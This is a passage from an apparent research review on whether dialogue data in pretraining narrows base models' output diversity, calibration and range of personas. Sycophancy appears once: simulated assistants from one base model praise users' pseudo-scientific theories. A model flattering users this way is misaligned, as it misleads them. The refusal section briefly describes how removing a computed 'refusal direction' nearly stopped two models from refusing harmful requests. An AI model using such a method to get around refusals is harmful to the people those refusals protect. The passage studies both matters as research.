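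A low MAUVE score can mean that the model's texts are too uniform, too erratic or about different subjects than the human texts. A model can also score high despite narrowing if researchers take only one text per prompt. A model that writes the same story every time it gets a given prompt may still match the collection of human texts, because the prompts differ.

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compare a model's uncertainty about its own text with its error on human text:

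gap = entropy on the model's own text − cross-entropy loss on human text

In the earlier example, a coin lands heads half the time and a model gives "heads" a probability of 0.9. The model's entropy is 0.33 and its loss is 1.20, so the gap is −0.88 after rounding, which indicates overconfidence. A positive gap means that the model's own text is more erratic than its skill at predicting human text would justify. A bad model can also have a gap of zero, for example by giving every token the same probability, so the gap is informative only alongside the loss. The loss rises when a model gives too little probability to things people write, and Cao and colleagues use it as their measure of diversity.

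### Errors that look like variety

Wrong answers tend to differ from one another more than right ones, so a model can become less varied simply by making fewer mistakes. To separate this effect from other narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues computed the embedding distance over all samples and again over correct samples only. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, about 83% of the fall in diversity after post-training remained when only correct answers were counted. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, only 38% remained, so most of the apparent narrowing there came from removing errors. The same correction matters when comparing base models, because the one trained with dialogue data will often answer more questions correctly.

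Base models make a different kind of mistake in open-ended writing, where there is no answer key. Cao and colleagues tracked entropy as base models continued stories and Wikipedia passages for up to 1,024 tokens. On human text, the loss stayed level or fell slightly, but on the models' own text, entropy kept rising. Their explanation is that sampling eventually picks a rare token, which gives the model an unfamiliar context and makes later tokens more erratic. The resulting text is more varied by most measures but worse to read. If dialogue data made a base model less likely to become erratic in this way, its diversity score could fall without any loss of ideas.

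Unreadable answers pose a similar problem. Suppose five of ten samples give the answer 12 and the software can't read an answer in the other five. Leaving out the unreadable samples gives an entropy of zero, whereas treating them as one extra category gives 0.69. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) uses the second method so that a model with many formatting failures does not look more concentrated than it is. But that method also counts formatting failures as variety. Reporting the share of unreadable samples separately avoids both problems.

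### How temperature and prompt format distort comparisons

A low sampling temperature can hide a difference in diversity between two base models. Suppose one model gives its most likely answer a probability of 40% and six others 10% each, while the second gives its most likely answer 55% and six others 7.5% each. At a temperature of 1, the difference is plain. At 0.25, the most likely answers get about 98% and 99.8%, so the models would look equally repetitive in a modest number of samples. Using different temperatures can also create a difference where none exists. If a researcher samples the first model at 1 and an identical copy at 0.5, the most likely answer's share rises from 40% to 73%.

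Sampling temperature affects published comparisons. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1. Using the same temperature makes the comparison fairer, but it probably understates how varied the base model is in normal use. In Cao and colleagues' measurements, lowering the temperature also reduces entropy and raises loss on human text, as instruction tuning does.

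Nucleus sampling (top-p) adds another distortion. It keeps the smallest set of likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.95 and discards the rest. With probabilities of 0.60, 0.34 and 0.06, all three tokens are kept, because the first two add up to only 0.94. With 0.60, 0.36 and 0.04, the third is discarded, so a difference of two percentage points determines whether that answer can occur at all. In its experiments on choosing numbers, *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) found such effects small compared with those of instruction tuning, but the effects of dialogue data in pretraining may also be smaller than those of instruction tuning.

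The prompt matters just as much. Given a bare request for a joke, a model trained without dialogue data may produce a joke, five more requests or the rest of a web page. These continuations look very diverse, but few are jokes. A model trained with dialogue data will produce a joke more often. Adding "Answer:" or a few worked examples makes both models more likely to produce a joke, but it also makes the prompt look more like dialogue data, and the mixture account predicts narrowing on such prompts.

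Springer and colleagues reduced the problem by starting the base models' stories with "Once upon a time". When Patel and colleagues tested instruction-trained models, they used the template from each model's own training, and a standard question-and-answer template for the model trained on ordinary documents. That is sensible for comparing usefulness, but in a diversity test, differences between templates could account for part of the result. A better test would give both models the same prompts in two styles, plain requests and openings of ordinary text, and check whether the models differ mainly on the requests.

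### What each comparison can show

Even a perfect measure needs a suitable comparison. From strongest to weakest, these are the four that researchers can make:

| Comparison | What differs besides dialogue data | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining runs with and without dialogue data | The text that takes its place | The effect of dialogue data |
| Checkpoints of one run before and after dialogue data enters | Learning rate, other new data, length of training | The combined effect of a training stage |
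| Base models from different families | Almost everything | A pattern worth testing |
| A base model and its post-trained version | Post-training; pretraining data is the same | The effect of post-training |

The last comparison is the most common. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026), for example, found that the diversity of OLMo 2 7B's outputs fell after SFT, again after preference optimisation and again after reinforcement learning. All four versions share the same pretraining, so the pretraining data cannot explain the differences between them. A small drop could mean that post-training did little or that the base model was already narrow, so the size of the drop does not show how much the pretraining data narrowed the model.

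Model families differ in pretraining data, but also in other ways that can affect a comparison. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* measures how uniformly models choose numbers from a set of 30, using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences from uniform probabilities. The Qwen2.5 7B base model scored 0.110 and the Qwen3 4B base model scored 0.196, so the newer model was less uniform. Qwen3's training data included model-written questions and answers, which could explain the difference, but the models also differ in size and total training data. Size may matter, since the smaller Qwen3 0.6B scored 0.225.

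Cao and colleagues found a similar pattern. In Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, larger base models had a somewhat smaller gap between entropy and loss on ordinary text, while in Llama 2 and Pythia size made almost no difference. They speculate that mid-training on higher-quality, less diverse data explains the contrast. Because the developers of three of the four families have not published their training details, they call for experiments with controlled data mixes.

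### Checkpoints before and after dialogue data

Comparing saved checkpoints from a single run avoids the differences between model families. The clearest jump between training stages is in ability rather than diversity. *How2Everything* (2026) scored OLMo 2 checkpoints on writing how-to procedures. The 7B model gained 1.6 points over the last fifth of pretraining, reaching 10.4, and then rose to 22.3 after mid-training. The 1B model went from 1.6 to 6.4, and post-training did not raise its score further. Average answer length stayed about the same, so it does not explain the gain. The instructions in OLMo 2's mid-training data may explain it, since how-to answers resemble what an assistant writes, but that stage also included other selected data and a falling learning rate.

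*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that participants trained together over the internet. The model has an unusually clean starting point because its main training phase used about 1.09 trillion tokens of web text. A final phase of 14.2 billion tokens was about 27% instructions, or about 0.35% of the whole run, and the rest was synthetic web text, code, mathematics and ordinary web text. After this phase, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, rose from 62.5% to 67.1%. Accuracy on HellaSwag, which asks for the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene, fell from 81.4% to 80.6%, and the other five benchmarks changed by 0.6 points or less.

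The HellaSwag result fits a slight loss of skill with ordinary text, but it is too small to be strong evidence. The developers also added the instructions along with three other new kinds of data, just as they raised the learning rate again before lowering it quickly. Trinity Large's two base checkpoints have similar confounds. Lidin and colleagues measured neither diversity nor calibration, but they released intermediate checkpoints that others could test.

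Researchers can follow Olmo 3 through all three stages of base-model training. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examines 21 checkpoints of the 7B model from pretraining, 12 from mid-training and 9 from the long-context stage. In one test, the model had to pick three very different words from a list of ten, and the researchers computed the probability of each of the 120 possible trios. Both early and late in training, the ten most varied trios together had a little under 10% of the total probability, close to the 8.3% expected if the model had no preference.

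The reported lack of change at the stage boundaries is weak evidence that mid-training leaves diversity intact. The model showed almost no preference for varied trios to begin with, so that preference had little room to fall. The test also measures whether a model recognises different words in a list, and a model could fail at that while still writing varied stories.

A more serious problem is that some abilities come and go during training even when the data mix stays the same. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-Training*, gave Olmo 3 32B a series of sums whose answers were 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a sum that broke the pattern. The model got the last sum right 81% of the time after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, never after 2.19 trillion and about 82% of the time after 2.21 trillion. Its accuracy on ordinary benchmarks was stable throughout.

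The persona tests showed similar swings. The researchers gave the model about 90 unremarkable facts about a historical figure and asked it to answer as that person. From 2 trillion tokens onward, the model worked out the name about 90% of the time in one test. But on questions that required further knowledge of the person, such as their doctor's name, accuracy ranged from 20% to 95% between neighbouring checkpoints. Each persona test had only five questions, which exaggerates the swings, but the sums came from a set of almost 500.

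A researcher who compared one checkpoint from before mid-training with one from after it could therefore mistake such a swing for an effect of dialogue data. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them, so a sound comparison needs several checkpoints on each side. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that calibration improves during pretraining, so longer training could also mask harm to calibration from dialogue data added at the end.

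Wen and colleagues left mid-training out of their main analysis but included its final checkpoint in tests of how well models generalise after post-training. A checkpoint from 4.5 trillion tokens did better on these tests than the final checkpoints of both pretraining and mid-training. Mid-training improved performance on tasks like those in the post-training data, but it did not improve performance on a science test after mathematics training or resistance to attacks that start the model's answer for it. The last base checkpoint may therefore not be the best for every purpose, but these results do not show that dialogue data did any harm.

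### Runs that differ only in dialogue data

A brief search found no experiment that pretrained matched models with and without dialogue data and measured their diversity, calibration or persona range, though one may exist. The closest is *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, which trained models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters on 128 billion tokens of web text. Some runs replaced 5% of the text with FLAN instructions, or 20% with a mix of general knowledge and dialogue, for roughly the last third of training. A control run used the same settings but continued on web text alone. FLAN made up about 1.7% of all tokens and the dialogue mix about 7%, far more than the instruction share in Olmo 3.

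The researchers then fine-tuned the models on four tasks and measured their loss on web text. For the 1-billion-parameter models, FLAN changed this loss by at most 0.009 and the dialogue mix by at most 0.029, with increases for some tasks and decreases for others. This is some evidence that neither dataset broadly damaged the models' ability to predict ordinary text, although the models were fine-tuned between training on that data and the measurement.

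However, average loss is too insensitive to rule out narrowing. In the earlier example of a rare author, cutting that author's probability from 1% to 0.01% raised the loss by only 0.036 in the contexts concerned. If those contexts make up 1% of web text, the average loss rises by less than 0.0004. A model could therefore almost lose such an author in request-like contexts without a visible change in average loss.

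A version of the experiment that needs less compute starts from one checkpoint and trains copies of it on different data. *Olmo 3* compared mid-training mixes with and without instructions and thinking traces, but reported only benchmark scores. Springer and colleagues measured diversity in an experiment that changed pretraining data. They added short notes on topic and content to pretraining documents and then, during post-training, protected what the model had learned about those notes. In their 2.5-billion-parameter model, this closed roughly 85% of the gap in story diversity between the post-trained model and the base model. The notes are not dialogue data, but the same measurements would work on models trained with and without dialogue data.

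Suitable models may already exist. Patel and colleagues trained 1.8-billion-parameter models on several versions of the same web corpus and released the models. The versions included the original pages, rephrased pages, pages with model-written questions, and the team's own instructions. On MixEval, the model trained on rephrased pages scored 22.8%, slightly below the 24.0% for original pages, while the one trained on pages with questions scored 27.1%. Comparing the variety of these models' outputs could help separate the effect of model-written wording from that of the question-and-answer form. This would be an extreme test, but it would require no new pretraining.

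## Do base models trained with dialogue data write more alike?

Some base models whose training included dialogue data write more alike when a prompt sounds like an assistant speaking, but it is unclear whether the dialogue data is the cause. No experiment has tested this directly, but three studies offer indirect evidence. They found uniform answers already present in base models, a large loss of variety during SFT, and a way of pretraining that lets a model keep much of its variety afterwards. Their explanations conflict on whether training on an assistant's answers creates the uniformity or only brings it out.

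### Metaphors from three base models

Fortier and colleagues asked the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B for metaphors about time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. They used metaphors because the images, such as the river in "time is a river", are easy to count. The plain prompt was "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", which the model then continued. The few-shot prompt first listed three familiar metaphors, such as love as a battlefield. The assistant prompt put "Sure! Happy to help." before the plain prompt. The researchers drew 100 samples per topic at a temperature of 1, with nucleus sampling at 0.9.

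With the plain prompt, the continuations varied widely. Llama's for nostalgia included the smell of vanilla in a grandmother's kitchen and "an addiction to an earlier, simpler time that never really existed". With the assistant prefix, each model had a favourite image for most topics:

| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
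| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |

Time is the extreme case. For the other four topics, the most common image made up between 16% and 56% of samples. The assistant prompt also produced the most similar metaphors in all three models, as measured by embedding similarity.

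The size of the effect is uncertain because continuations of the plain prompt are hard to score. The counting software looked for an image straight after "is a", but many of these continuations took some other form, so it could miss repeated images. Fortier and colleagues treat this variation in form as a kind of diversity. Embedding similarity does not rely on the "is a" pattern, but sentences with the same structure also tend to have more similar embeddings.

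Samples also converged without the assistant's voice. In a further test on metaphors for time, a prompt listing three common ones led to the river in 82% of samples and the thief in 17%. Three less conventional examples cut the river to 27%, and 26 other images made up most of the rest. Examples about nature shifted the answers towards mist, seeds and fog. On the mixture account, a list of clichés suggests an author who writes clichés, and "Sure! Happy to help." may also suggest such an author. The researchers did not try an equally cheerful opening from someone other than an assistant, so the prefix may have worked through its conventional tone rather than anything the models learned from dialogue data.

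Qwen3 converged with less prompting than the others. Fortier and colleagues tentatively suggest that its pretraining contained more instruction-like text. That fits what Alibaba has reported about Qwen3's data, but Olmo 3 also trained on dialogue data, and the two families differ in other ways. With the assistant prefix, Qwen3's samples were no more uniform than the others'. Its most common images averaged 41% of samples across the five topics, compared with 44% for Llama and 46% for Olmo 3.

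### What a few fine-tuning examples can add

Fortier and colleagues then tested whether SFT creates such favourites. They fine-tuned the Llama base model on 950 examples from LIMA, a small instruction dataset that contains no requests for metaphors. They added 30 metaphors on other topics, which taught the model the form of the answer without using any of the images under study. The model still clearly favoured one image for four of the five topics, and the most common image made up 39% of samples on average. Those preferences must have come from pretraining, since the fine-tuning data did not supply them.

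In separate runs, the researchers added one more metaphor for each topic. When this was the model's existing favourite, its share of samples rose to between 48% and 92%, with an average of 69%. When it was the sixth most common metaphor, its share reached only 1% to 12%. When it was an implausible food image, such as time as a sandwich, the model did not adopt it, and the river remained the favourite for time at 48%. These runs trained a small set of added weights, but updating the whole network gave similar results. The researchers conclude that SFT can amplify convergence but not introduce it.

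That conclusion depends on the amount of data. When the researchers repeated the sandwich metaphor five to seven times, the model did learn to use it. Training made about 14 passes over the data, so the model saw a single copy about 14 times and five copies about 70 times in total. Fortier and colleagues still regard one copy as a fair test, because models converge on many images that never appear in their fine-tuning data.

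Amplification is probably the greater concern for dialogue data in pretraining. A chatbot's favourite metaphors are mostly clichés that ordinary text already contains, so a dataset of its answers would rarely introduce a new one. In this experiment, one extra example per topic raised the favourite metaphor's average share from 39% to 69%. A single example would have far less influence among trillions of tokens, but a large synthetic dataset could repeat the same metaphor thousands of times.

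The favourites also changed between tests, so it is hard to treat them as fixed preferences already present in the model. With the assistant prefix, Llama's most common images for nostalgia, language and hope were a time machine, a bridge and light. After fine-tuning on the 30 unrelated metaphors, they were a photograph, a map and a compass. Olmo 3's base model favoured the thief as an image for time, but every sample answer that Fortier and colleagues print from its post-trained versions uses the river. Those are single samples from a different prompt, so they only hint that post-training replaced the favourite. Fortier and colleagues suggest that a base model holds several competing associations and that prompts and fine-tuning data bring out different ones.

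These experiments cover five topics and one kind of task, and the fine-tuning used one base model and fewer than 1,000 examples. The researchers also compared answers to 100 varied open-ended requests, but only from post-trained models. For Olmo 3 7B, the average similarity between answers was 0.79 after SFT and 0.83 at the end of post-training. Most of the similarity was therefore present after SFT, but the test cannot show how much SFT added because it has no figure for the base model.

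### Olmo 3 during post-training

Karouzos and colleagues did measure the base model, and found a large drop in output diversity at SFT. They followed Olmo 3 7B along several post-training routes, measuring diversity as the average embedding distance between 16 answers to each prompt. In the reasoning route, SFT used about 2.3 million examples written by two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. In the chat route, SFT continued from that reasoning model with about 2.2 million examples from more sources, including several versions of GPT. Both routes then used preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. The researchers removed the written reasoning before measuring, so the results apply only to the final answers.

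Averaged over 15 tasks, SFT on the two teachers' reasoning reduced semantic diversity to 38% of the base model's level. The later stages of that route changed little, and the finished model was also at 38%. In the chat route, the new data in the broader SFT restored part of the loss, bringing diversity to 62%. Preference optimisation then lowered it by 23 percentage points and reinforcement learning by another 5, leaving 34%. Models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning lost far less diversity than those trained to imitate the teachers' answers, keeping 93% on average.

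On school maths problems, the distance between correct answers fell from 0.135 in the base model to 0.060 after SFT on reasoning, so fewer mistakes do not fully explain the loss of diversity.

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the partial recovery to the wider range of sources. They put the median recovery at 40% of the lost diversity, but it differed greatly between tasks:

| Task | Base model | After reasoning SFT | After broader SFT | Finished chat model |
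|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing stories | 0.540 | 0.240 | 0.276 | 0.202 |
| Value-laden conversations (PRISM) | 0.408 | 0.100 | 0.141 | 0.090 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.353 | 0.119 | 0.327 | 0.115 |
| Algebra | 0.146 | 0.054 | 0.132 | 0.057 |

The broader data recovered almost 90% of the loss on TruthfulQA and about 85% on algebra, but only about 12% on stories and 13% on PRISM, where variety matters most. The broader data also differed from the reasoning data in subject and format, and the chat route started from a model that had already narrowed, so the experiment cannot show how much of the recovery came from having more teachers.

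The researchers also tested whether writing out the reasoning caused the narrowing, by making the reasoning models answer directly. Diversity hardly changed on most tasks, and they conclude that the narrowing is in the weights, not the answer format. Summarisation is an exception in their figures. When the finished reasoning model answered directly, the distance between its summaries of Reddit posts rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The summaries also got much worse, so some of that variety may come from errors.

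The same examples could plausibly narrow a base model if a developer used them in pretraining. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the narrowing during SFT to next-token training itself. A model that learns to predict the answers of two similar teachers learns to reproduce their narrow range. Pretraining uses the same loss function, and their explanation doesn't depend on when the model sees the data.

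But such examples make up a much smaller share of mid-training, which mixes them with web pages and code. Olmo 3's base model provides a partial test. According to *Olmo 3*, the model's mid-training included 1.87 billion tokens of reasoning from QwQ, one of the two teachers in the later SFT stage. The base model was still varied enough to lose 62% of its diversity afterwards. A small share of a teacher's text in mid-training therefore reduced diversity much less than a whole stage of it did. It may still have reduced diversity somewhat, since the study has no diversity figure from before mid-training.

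*The Alignment Tax* (2026), which compares Qwen3 14B with its instruction-tuned version, has the same limitation. Across 200 TruthfulQA questions with ten answers each, the base model's answers formed 9.26 distinct groups on average and the tuned model's formed 3.58. The paper concludes that post-training causes the uniformity and pretraining does not. However, it grouped answers by shared pairs of words, so two paraphrases of one idea could count as different. On the same benchmark, Karouzos and colleagues found only about five effective meanings among 16 answers from Olmo 3's base model at a temperature of 1. The models differ, but the contrast suggests that answers can nearly all be worded differently and still repeat much of the same content.

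Both results are still evidence against the idea that today's base models are already as uniform as chat models. Kang and colleagues found the same ordering outside question-answering, where each base model continued Reddit conversations in more varied ways than its instruction-tuned version did.

### Pretraining on annotated text

Springer and colleagues changed the pretraining data as well, to separate two things that SFT teaches together. Example answers show a model how to respond well, but they also show it which subjects, settings and characters to choose. In symbols:

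p(y | x) = ∫ R(z | x) Q(y | x, z) dz

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and z is the answer's content, such as a story's setting. R is the probability of choosing that content, and Q is the probability of wording it a particular way. Ordinary SFT replaces both R and Q with those of the example answers. The researchers wanted to keep the broad R from pretraining and take only Q from SFT.

To do this, they had a Qwen3 model write short notes on each passage of the pretraining text, such as "location: Paris" or "topic: family". They placed the notes before the passage, so the model being trained learned to predict in general terms what might come next and then to write it. During SFT, they put similar notes before each example answer but left the notes out of the loss. The model learned to write answers that fit the notes, with no direct pressure to change which notes it would choose. When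 it receives a request, it writes its own notes and then the answer, and the user sees only the answer.

The researchers trained models of three sizes and measured the entropy of eight attributes across stories that began "Once upon a time". Higher numbers mean more varied stories:

| Model | 0.6B | 1B | 2.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary text | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| Base model, annotated text | 8.51 | 8.27 | 8.27 |
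| Ordinary pretraining and SFT | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| Annotated pretraining and SFT | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
| The same model without writing notes first | 6.26 | 6.48 | 7.01 |

Annotation closed about 85% of the gap at the largest size, 73% at the smallest and 56% in between. It helped by preserving the base models' variety through SFT, though it did not consistently make the base models themselves more varied. The loss in ability was small. The two 2.5-billion-parameter models averaged 62.3% and 62.4% on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests.

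Some of the gain may depend on which model labeled the stories. When GPT-5.4 assigned the labels instead of a Qwen3 model, the 2.5-billion-parameter models scored 8.10 with annotation and 7.39 without, half the original difference. Some of the extra variety may also come from incoherence. In one printed example, a story introduces a woman named Amira and then names its two characters Mir Hussein and Abbey.

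When the largest model wrote without notes, it scored 7.01, barely above ordinary SFT. Its direct answers had narrowed almost as much as usual, so the extra variety came from the notes. Springer and colleagues also tried annotated SFT on a model with ordinary pretraining. At 1 billion parameters, the only size with a published figure, it scored 7.06, about 40% of the way from ordinary SFT to the full method. They conclude that annotation in pretraining is essential. But in this ablation they also let SFT change the model's choice of notes, which may partly explain the lower score.

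The study also bears on dialogue data, because 9.6% of its pretraining mix was a component labelled Tulu_Flan, and both names refer to instruction data. That is roughly a hundred times the share of instructions in Olmo 3's whole training run. The base models still wrote much more varied stories than the same models after SFT, so a base model can write varied fiction even when instruction data is spread through its pretraining. The mixture account would predict little harm here anyway, because "Once upon a time" looks more like the start of a storybook than a request to an assistant. The study had no comparison model trained without the instructions, so their effect remains unknown.

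### Latent preference or learned narrowness?

Fortier and colleagues argue that convergence may arise naturally from the way language models train, and that more varied SFT data might not prevent it. If so, removing dialogue data from pretraining might not help much either. The opposing view is that a model becomes about as uniform as the answers it trains on, and that dialogue data narrows it because assistants' answers are narrow.

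A second experiment by Springer and colleagues supports the opposing view. They fine-tuned a 2.5-billion-parameter model on about 200,000 short stories written by GPT-4o-mini, varying the number of topics (5, 14 or 48) and author personas (8, 12 or 23). After ordinary SFT, the model's stories were more varied when the training data was more varied, and training on fewer topics led to fewer topics in the output. The model and the number of stories stayed the same, so the difference came from the variety of the data.

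Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, give a mathematical reason to expect this. They define C as the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt match. If p is the distribution of answers in the data and q is the model's, then:

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p‖q)

KL(p‖q) is how far the model's loss lies above the lowest possible loss on that data. In the earlier example, 80% of the assistant's metaphors for time use a river, so two of them match at least 64% of the time. If the model's loss on the choice of image is within 0.04 nats of the minimum, two of its own images must match at least 44% of the time. This holds however the model was trained, including by pretraining. But it is of little use for long answers, because the excess loss adds up over tokens. At 0.01 nats per token, a 100-token answer has a KL of 1, and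 the limit on the difference in match rates is also 1, which allows any amount of variety.

Skobelev and colleagues found that fine-tuning can make a model's output more or less varied. They fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models on people's answers to three large surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the models gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. With enough data, all four came close to the human level. On programming problems, some models' solutions were initially more varied than people's and others were less varied, and fine-tuning moved both groups towards the human level. SFT can therefore increase variety when the data is varied, which is hard to explain if SFT only reveals preferences from pretraining.

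These findings are compatible with the metaphor experiments if we account for the amount of data. With only one sandwich example among almost 1,000, a model stays far from matching its training data, so its older preferences dominate. Thousands of examples on the same kind of question bring it much closer to matching that data. The partial recovery in Olmo 3's chat route, though confounded, is also consistent with the data mattering.

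The effect of model size is another reason to doubt that next-token prediction alone makes stories converge. Springer and colleagues compared released Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models on the same story task. Larger base models wrote more varied stories, while larger instruction-tuned models generally wrote less varied ones. If predicting ordinary text were enough to make stories converge, the larger base models should have written more uniform stories too, because they predict text better.

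Fortier and colleagues may be right that some preferences form before post-training, but those preferences could still come from dialogue data. Olmo 3 and Qwen3 were trained on such data, Llama 3.1 may have been, and the web text used to train all three may have included chatbot answers. A preference for rivers could come from human writing, from synthetic instructions in mid-training, or from both. The researchers mention a preliminary check in which an image's frequency in pretraining text did not by itself predict convergence.

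Ordinary writing probably supplies most of the favourite answers, with dialogue data making them more dominant in contexts that resemble a request. The metaphor experiments support the first claim fairly well, since a river is a cliché even without chatbots. The second claim rests mainly on SFT experiments, which use a much larger dose of dialogue data than pretraining does. Older base models could help separate the two influences. If a model trained before ChatGPT chose the river after "Sure! Happy to help." just as often as newer models do, dialogue data would not be needed to explain the result. If the prefix made little difference to that model but a list of clichés still brought out the river, dialogue data would be a much more likely cause.

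## Do these base models play fewer authors and characters?

Dialogue data could change a model's default persona, the one it produces when the prompt doesn't specify who is speaking, or it could make some personas impossible to elicit with any prompt. There is fair evidence that recent base models readily answer as a chatbot when a prompt looks like a chat. There is little sign that they have lost other personas, and they still continue forum threads in varied and fairly human ways. But most of the measurements compare base models with post-trained ones, not base models trained with and without dialogue data.

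### Refusals from base models

Refusing harmful requests is typical of the assistant persona, and many researchers assumed that models learn it only in post-training. In 2024, researchers tested this by giving 100 harmful requests to the base models Qwen1.5 0.5B, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Meta's LLaMA 1 7B. The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Both groups refused about 3% of harmless requests.

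The prompts labelled the two speakers as a user and an assistant, so the result is only about the default in a chat.

LLaMA 1 is the most informative of the three, because Meta collected its web text before ChatGPT came out. It also refused about half of the harmful requests, so a model does not need chatbot text to learn to refuse, since people also turn down requests to help with crimes. Qwen and Gemma often refused much as a chat model would, while LLaMA 1's refusals tended to be short and blunt. The researchers counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot", "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", so the 48% combines refusals that a person might write with refusals that only a chatbot would. Counting only the answers in which the speaker claims to be an AI would reveal more about the effect of dialogue data.

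The researchers also looked at the models' activations, the lists of numbers that a network computes for each token. They subtracted the average activations on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones, which gave a "refusal direction". Adding a refusal direction to the activations while a model writes, which is called steering, raised the base models' refusal rate on harmful requests to more than 88%. Removing the direction almost stopped Qwen and Gemma from refusing but made little difference to LLaMA 1. When the researchers steered LLaMA 1 with a direction from its own activations, it often answered that it didn't understand the request or couldn't help.

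These differences fit the idea that dialogue data gave newer base models a chatbot's way of refusing. Alibaba has reported adding instruction data to Qwen2's pretraining, as it had for earlier Qwen models, so the Qwen model in this test had probably trained on some. But three models are too few to tell whether the idea is right, and LLaMA 1 was also less capable in general, sometimes just repeating the instruction.

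*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) also reports a refusal direction in the Llama 3.1 8B base model. However, post-training changed the direction, and the base model's version had only a limited effect on the post-trained models. The same was true of the Qwen and Gemma models from the 2024 experiment. Post-training therefore does more than strengthen the base model's existing tendency to refuse.

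Some researchers now deliberately include refusals in pretraining data. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes the RefuseWeb dataset, in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other declines and explains why. To make the data more varied and realistic, the researchers replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names and occupations, such as student and teacher. As a result, a model may also learn to make other characters, such as teachers and people with ordinary names, refuse the way an assistant does.

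### The AI characters that a base model writes

A base model can write many kinds of AI character when a prompt calls for an AI. In 2025, a researcher gave the base version of DeepSeek V3.1 a single line introducing a conversation between a human and Claude-5, GPT-5 or Grok-5, none of which had come out when DeepSeek's training data ended. The researcher collected 50 continuations for each name at a temperature of 1.

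Many of the continuations were incoherent, and a few turned into stories or research papers. Others showed a realistic assistant explaining a pendulum or helping with code. But one AI character believed it was a nurse from the Second World War, another declared in 2017 that it was conscious, and a third acted as the minion of a domineering ChatGPT. This base model's portrayals of AI evidently came from fiction and role-play as well as from records of real chatbots.

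The simulated conversations also showed clear signs of real chatbot text. One simulated Claude introduced itself with Anthropic's stock description, as an assistant the company had made to be helpful, harmless and honest. Several assistants praised users' vague or pseudo-scientific theories. In some conversations the supposed human also wrote like a chatbot, and the two sides exchanged ever grander compliments. The researcher took this as a sign that the web now contains many conversations between language models. Synthetic chats in the training data could have the same effect. In either case, dialogue data might narrow the range of human characters in a conversation as well as the range of assistants.

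In this informal experiment, the researcher picked out striking examples by hand, did not count how often each type of character appeared, and did not compare the model with an older base model. The experiment shows that the assistant persona in one recent base model was far from uniform, but not whether that persona has become more or less varied over time.

### Training one base model on different texts

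A more direct way to study the default persona is to change the training text and see whether the default changes. In *Experiences Build Characters*, Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026) continued the pretraining of Llama 3 8B separately on about 69 million tokens from each of eleven sources, such as classic literature, court opinions, and technology forums with computer code. Each resulting model answered a questionnaire that scores five personality traits from 1 to 5.

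Some personality scores changed noticeably. Neuroticism fell from 3.14 to 2.75 after training on classic literature, and extraversion fell from 3.33 to 2.91 after training on technology forums and code. Wang and colleagues conclude that training on a particular kind of text gives a model a stable personality.

The scores are too close to chance to support that conclusion. Random answers on a five-point scale would average 3, with a standard deviation of about 1.41. The original model's averages ranged from 3.07 to 3.33 and its standard deviations from 1.32 to 1.44. Extraversion fell in all eleven models, whatever text they were trained on, so the extra training itself may have caused part of the change. A base model that imitates many people also has no single personality to measure, and a mixture of their answers would likewise have an average near the middle and a wide spread. None of the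 eleven text selections consisted of chats between users and assistants, so the experiment provides little evidence about dialogue data.

### Speaking for people in real conversations

Kang and colleagues provide the best evidence on which personas context can still bring out. They stopped real conversations just before a person's turn and had language models write that turn eight times. The conversations came from five collections: Reddit threads, two sets of people's chats with chatbots (WildChat and LMSYS-Chat), and two sets in which people worked through a task, either making travel and restaurant bookings (MultiWOZ) or planning a trip (DialOp).

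The base models continued the conversation from plain text that ended with the person's label. The post-trained models were instructed to continue as that person. The study covered seven pairs of models from the Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, with 7 to 24 billion parameters.

On Reddit and the two chatbot collections, the base models with more than 10 billion parameters had MAUVE scores of 0.95 to 0.97, so their turns as a group were very similar to the ones people wrote. The post-trained versions of the same models scored 0.50 to 0.90. The base models also gave more varied answers to the same prompt. On Reddit, their eight continuations had Vendi scores of 6.2 to 6.4, compared with 3.3 to 5.1 after post-training.

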